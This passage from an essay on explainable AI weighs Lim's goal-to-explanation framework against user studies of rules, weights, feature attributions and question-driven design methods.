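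Wang and colleagues used their framework both to design the tool and to interpret how clinicians used it. If a clinician checked a vital sign after seeing a high risk score, the researchers could reasonably describe this as testing a hypothesis, but that description would fit almost any careful use of evidence. The sessions show that the framework can describe how doctors reason, but they don't show that it helps designers choose better explanations.

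### If people vary, what is the table for?

A user's goal alone doesn't determine which explanations they can use. If a designer treated the pathways as a fixed table matching goals to explanations, users looking for a fault would get only Inputs, Why and Why Not. In the library scenario, this would have taken What If away from the woman who used it to tell a bad rule from a bad reading. In the hospital, it would have removed the past patients and counterfactual rules that clinicians used to find alternative diagnoses.

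Wang and colleagues reply that theories of reasoning justify the different questions. Two people who want to find the same fault may reason differently. One may compare what happened with what they expected, which suits a Why Not question, while the other may form a hypothesis and test it, which suits a What If question. On this view, the variety of choices in the Laksa studies is to be expected, and the theory is meant to explain why each choice makes sense.

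This account fits the evidence better than a fixed table does, but it makes the framework less useful for choosing an explanation in advance. Designers have to know how users will reason as well as what they want, and the same person may reason in several ways within half an hour, as the clinicians did.

A defender of the table could also reply that people's choices are a poor guide to what works. The woman who compared How To conditions by hand would have done better with Why Not, so her choice is no reason to give her How To. The reply is fair for some of the variety in people's choices, but not all of it, because the What If test in the same scenario was a good one. To separate useful variety from habit, a study would have to assign people different explanations for the same goal and measure how well they did. The 2009 experiment did this, but only for learning, and the types that the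 pathways reserve for finding causes worked best.

Because of this variety, Wang and colleagues called for more work on integrating several explanations into one. The Laksa study shows how difficult that is. Its participants could choose from nine questions, and an answer could contain up to nine reasons. One participant grew so tired of asking that she felt she was learning less about her friend as she went on. Another suggested a limit of three or four reasons.

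## Does the matching survive newer tests and rival accounts?

Unlike Lim's 2009 experiment, *Rules or Weights?* tested people on two goals: predicting an AI's output and changing it.

The AI sorted either wines or mushrooms into two types, using six attributes of each. It was a neural network, which is too complicated to show anyone directly, so the researchers explained it using simpler models that matched its output in 90% of cases. One group of participants saw a weight for each attribute. Multiplying each attribute's value by its weight and adding the results gives a total whose sign determines the type. Another group saw rules arranged as a small decision tree, and a third saw a mixture of weights and rules. Each of the 340 participants first predicted the AI's output 40 times, with the explanation sometimes on screen and sometimes hidden. They then tried 40 times to change the output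 by altering one attribute. In total, they completed about 27,000 trials.

| Task | Wine | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, explanation on screen | No clear difference | Rules 78.7%, weights 65.6% |
| Predict, explanation hidden | Weights 72.3%, rules 63.9% | No clear difference |
| Change the output | Weights 43.6%, rules 26.8% | No clear difference |

Rules won only one comparison, but they should have won all of them if feature attributions were no use for prediction and control, as Lim and his co-authors suggested in 2019. Wherever there was a clear winner, it was weights for the wine data and rules for the mushroom data, whatever the task. A designer who knew only the user's goal therefore could not have picked the better explanation for either dataset. The results probably differed between datasets because the wine data are closer to linear, which suits a weighted sum, while the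 mushroom data are less linear and also produced a slightly smaller tree.

Having to remember the explanation also hurt people who had learned from rules. When the tree was hidden, their prediction accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. So a designer also needs to know whether users will be able to see the explanation when they need it, which the 2019 pathways don't consider.

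These figures cover only people who could read the explanations. The researchers excluded another 300 recruits who failed a short comprehension test.

### How people used the explanations

The pathways depend on claims about how people reason, and the same project studied that reasoning directly. Before the main experiment, 24 students thought aloud while doing both tasks, and the researchers identified seven strategies.

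Students used three strategies for prediction. When shown weights, some did rough arithmetic on the largest factors, while others remembered which way each attribute pushed the prediction and estimated the overall balance without calculating it. When shown rules, they followed the decision tree from one threshold to the next.

The other four were for changing the output. Students with rules moved a value across a threshold, usually the first or last threshold on the path. Students with weights either adjusted an influential attribute by intuition or calculated the exact change. With either explanation, some repeated a change they had made before, although it might not suit the new case.

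The exact method, which the paper calls inverse calculation, is the most relevant to the 2019 claim. One student had a mushroom with a total of 290 and needed to make the total negative. The factor for Height was 90, so lowering Height by one unit would lower the total by 90. Height therefore had to fall by more than 290 / 90, or about 3.22. He suggested lowering it by 4, which would bring the total to 290 − 360 = −70.

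The researchers then built CoXAM, a computer model of a person who chooses among these strategies. It rates each strategy s by

V(s) = U(s) − γT(s)

where U is the chance of success, T is the expected time in seconds and γ is the cost of each second. The model allows one second for reading a number and two for a mental calculation, and it can forget what it has read. It learns by trial and error which strategy has the highest value.

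When CoXAM had both kinds of explanation for wine, following the tree took 9.1 seconds and judging the weights by eye took 11.1. With a penalty of 0.02 per second, judging by eye would have to be more than four percentage points more accurate to make up for the extra time. It was only slightly more accurate, so the model chose the tree. A real user might do the same, which is another reason people may not choose the explanation that would serve them best.

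CoXAM's accuracy correlated with participants' accuracy across the experiment's conditions, at 0.91 for prediction and 0.72 for changing the output. The researchers had tuned the model to each participant's own answers, which makes these correlations less impressive. Its account of which strategies participants used in the main experiment is also an inference, since nobody asked them.

In the model, the best way to reason from a given explanation seems to depend on the data. With weights for wine, judging by eye was right 73.3% of the time and rough arithmetic 48.1%. For mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 62.7% compared with 52.8% for judging by eye, probably because the numbers were smaller and easier to add. A pathway from a goal through one way of reasoning to one type of explanation doesn't account for this difference.

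### When a threshold misleads

Rules did surprisingly poorly on wine, given that they contain the thresholds that Lim and his co-authors considered essential for control. The thresholds in the experiment came from the stand-in tree, not the AI. Suppose the tree puts a threshold at 11% alcohol and the AI's output changes at 11.5%. The tree and the AI will give the same output for a wine at 9% or 13%, so the tree works well for predicting the AI's output. But someone who wants to change that output may raise the alcohol to 11.1% and fail.

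Several of the paper's findings fit this explanation. People given rules made smaller changes than people given weights, and simulated users succeeded more often when they went well past the apparent boundary. The researchers conclude that the boundaries in the explanations differed substantially from the AI's own. This problem can't arise in the exercise detector, because the system consists of the rules themselves.

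Prediction therefore seems to tolerate an approximate explanation better than control does. Liao and Varshney (2021) similarly suggest in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that approximate rules or similar cases may be enough to predict what a system will do, while diagnosing a precise fault may require a causal chain. This agrees with Lim that the goal matters, but it means choosing how accurate an explanation should be as well as its type.

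The success of weights doesn't fully refute the 2019 claim either. The weights in the experiment were global, so the same factors applied to every case, and they showed users how much the total would change for each unit of an attribute. Most feature attributions give scores for a single case and don't include that figure.

SHAP, for example, measures an attribute's contribution relative to the average case. Suppose the student's mushroom had a Height of 5 and the average was 3. If a linear model multiplied Height by 90, SHAP would give Height a score of 90 × (5 − 3) = 180. Someone who saw only the score and the Height might divide 180 by 5, get 36 per unit, and conclude that Height had to fall by about 8, which is more than the mushroom's entire Height.

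Every group also saw an explanation at some point, so the 43.6% shows only that weights were better than a misleading tree, not that they were better than no explanation.

### Scores for one case at a time

The same team did include a group with no explanation when it studied feature scores for single cases. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 335 people predict an AI's output for wine quality, a person's income or a type of forest. Some saw feature attributions from LIME or SHAP, with bars pointing towards one output or the other. Others saw feature importance, which keeps only the scores that support the AI's prediction and doesn't show which output they support.

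| Correct predictions | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution on screen | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance on screen | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Learned with attribution, then hidden | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Learned with importance, then hidden | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No explanation | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Attribution looks excellent for prediction in the first row, but that row mostly measures whether people can read the chart, because bars that point towards an output come close to revealing it. In the 20 interviews before the experiment, everyone who had attributions added up the bars and chose the side with more. Outside an experiment, the AI produces an attribution for a case only once it has dealt with that case, so the user would already have the answer.

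The benefit is much weaker in the rows with hidden explanations, which are a better test of whether people had learned to predict the AI. On the forest data, people who had learned with attributions did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. According to the paper's summary, earlier training with either kind of score gave a significant advantage, but in the detailed results only training with importance scores on the wine data did.

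Importance scores, which leave out the direction of an attribution, were simpler to look at but harder to use, and they led to more varied reasoning, some of it wrong. One student decided that the output was Type 1 whenever acidity (labeled "vinegar taint" in the interface) had a higher score than alcohol, and ignored the actual values. According to the team's model, between 22% and 35% of sessions that showed importance scores fitted a strategy that didn't use them.

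CoAX doesn't test control, so it provides no evidence for or against the more important half of the 2019 claim. It supports a narrower version of the half about prediction, in which scores for single cases help people read off the current output but do little to help them predict the next one.

### Do people want different explanations for different goals?

The better explanation changed with the goal in two psychology experiments. Miller used this finding, from Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo's *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*, to support the general idea of matching explanations to goals. In the first experiment, 412 participants read about invented organisms and objects and rated explanations from 1 to 9. One organism, the glenta, rises to the ocean surface during the day. A mechanistic explanation was that light-seeking receptors control its motion, and a teleological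 one was that surfacing helps it replenish its oxygen. A formal explanation was that it is a glenta, and glentas do this.

Participants expected to make predictions about new organisms afterwards, based on either the organisms' causes, their functions or their categories. Those expecting to reason from causes rated mechanistic explanations 7.44 on average and teleological ones 6.57. Those expecting to reason from functions rated mechanistic explanations 6.64 and teleological ones 7.49.

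The second experiment, with 496 people, found the same reversal in a different task, in which participants imagined assisting a museum director. It also fixed the foil by asking why the glenta rises "as opposed to not rising". For Lim's framework, this suggests that a goal does more than determine which contrast a person has in mind, because two people with different goals can ask the same Why Not question and want different answers.

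The effect of goals was small, though, and participants rated some kinds of explanation well above others whatever their goal. Those who would be reasoning from categories liked formal explanations a little more than others did, but still rated them only 4.03, compared with 7.46 for mechanistic ones. On a standard measure, the effect size in the first experiment was 0.040 for the match between goal and explanation and 0.770 for the kind of explanation alone.

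Contrastive explanations, which Lim and Miller both favour, did less well as a general choice in a more recent survey. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each of 698 people one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and asked them to rank six styles of explanation. "Complete" explanations, which listed all the reasons, ranked first overall for being understandable, useful and trustworthy. Comparisons with one similar case that had the same outcome did worst when they mentioned only a few differences.

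The refused loan was an exception. In that scenario, people preferred either a counterfactual, which stated the job and income that would have got the loan approved, or a comparison with a successful applicant. One would expect this from Lim's framework, since a refused applicant has an obvious reason to want control. But Ahn and colleagues didn't assign goals, and their scenarios also differed in urgency, seriousness and the expertise they required, any of which could have affected the rankings.

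The success of complete explanations may not carry over to larger systems. The loan example had only a few reasons, whereas Wang and colleagues' hospital tool had 833 inputs. Even with the short lists, participants found it harder to pick out the important information in complete explanations, although they felt these helped them understand the decision most. The survey is stronger evidence against using contrast by default than for telling users everything.

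### Starting with what a person can change

Philosophers have reached a position like Lim's without starting from types of explanation. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that intelligibility has no value in itself. It is worth having only if it helps people achieve their goals, and someone who can achieve all of them with an opaque system has no reason to ask for a change. They divide people into three groups by their goals:

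- Engineers want to build or improve the system, so they need to know its internal causes, such as its architecture and training.
- Users want to apply it to a task, so they need to know what it is for and when it works well.
- Affectees are people whom its decisions affect, such as someone a face recognition system identifies. They can change at most the inputs, so they need to know which inputs make a difference.

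The last group needs explanations close to Lim's Why Not, How To and What If. Zhou and Danks add that an explanation for affectees need not describe how the system actually works. A program that calculates x² − y² and one that calculates (x + y)(x − y) take different steps to the same result, and an affectee doesn't need to know which one was used. The other two groups need information that Lim's eight types mostly lack. Inputs and Why explanations include little about how engineers trained a model, and Outputs explanations list what a system can report but not when a user should rely on it.

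Zhou and Danks say that one person can belong to several groups but probably moves between them rather than having all the groups' goals at once. The clinicians who tried the hospital tool moved between explanations in a similar way. Zhou and Danks state what information people need, but they leave out Lim's middle step, which is how people will reason with that information. They also offer no experiment.

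Their most surprising conclusion is that a false statement can make a system more intelligible, as long as the error doesn't interfere with the person's goal. The stand-in tree for wine is a good test of this. Though false, it helped people predict the AI when they had the tree in front of them, but it was wrong about what they needed to know to change the output.

### Starting with the question

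The approach closest to Lim's in practice reverses his order, beginning with the questions users ask and then finding out why they ask them. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and others who work on the user experience of AI products, and compiled a bank of questions that users might have. They took the idea of representing users' needs as questions partly from Lim and Dey's intelligibility types.

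*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the question bank into a four-step method. Designers first collect users' questions, then sort them and decide which matter most, then work with engineers to find a technique that can answer each kind, and finally test and revise the design. A guide, which Liao and colleagues call a "suggestion only", lists techniques for each kind of question, such as LIME or SHAP for Why and counterfactuals for How To.

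The guide improves on Lim's list in at least one place. It separates "How to be that" (what would change the output) from "How to still be this" (what would keep it the same). Anchors belong under the second question, although Lim and his co-authors had recommended them for the first. With the questions separated, the jogger could use an anchor to learn which readings will keep her detector on "not exercising", without mistaking it for advice on how to change the result.

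Liao and colleagues tried the method on a system that predicts a patient's risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. One participant first asked why a patient was at risk, then what she could change about the patient's care, and then which population the training data covered. She said she wanted to know this last point to decide when to rely on her own experience instead. Her last question is about trust, a goal for which Lim and his co-authors had not worked out a pathway, and their eight types of explanation do not include training data.

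She also had long experience with AI and asked 12 questions, the most of anyone, while another participant asked only three. Liao and colleagues noticed that experience affected the number and variety of questions people had. Lim and Dey had met a similar problem in their 2009 surveys. The people who understand AI least may have the greatest need for an explanation and the most trouble asking for it. Liao and colleagues suggest using the question bank as a checklist when designers can't reach enough users, which would also help with users who don't know what to ask. But designers can't use a checklist to determine which unasked questions are worth answering, so a theory of how people reason would still be useful.
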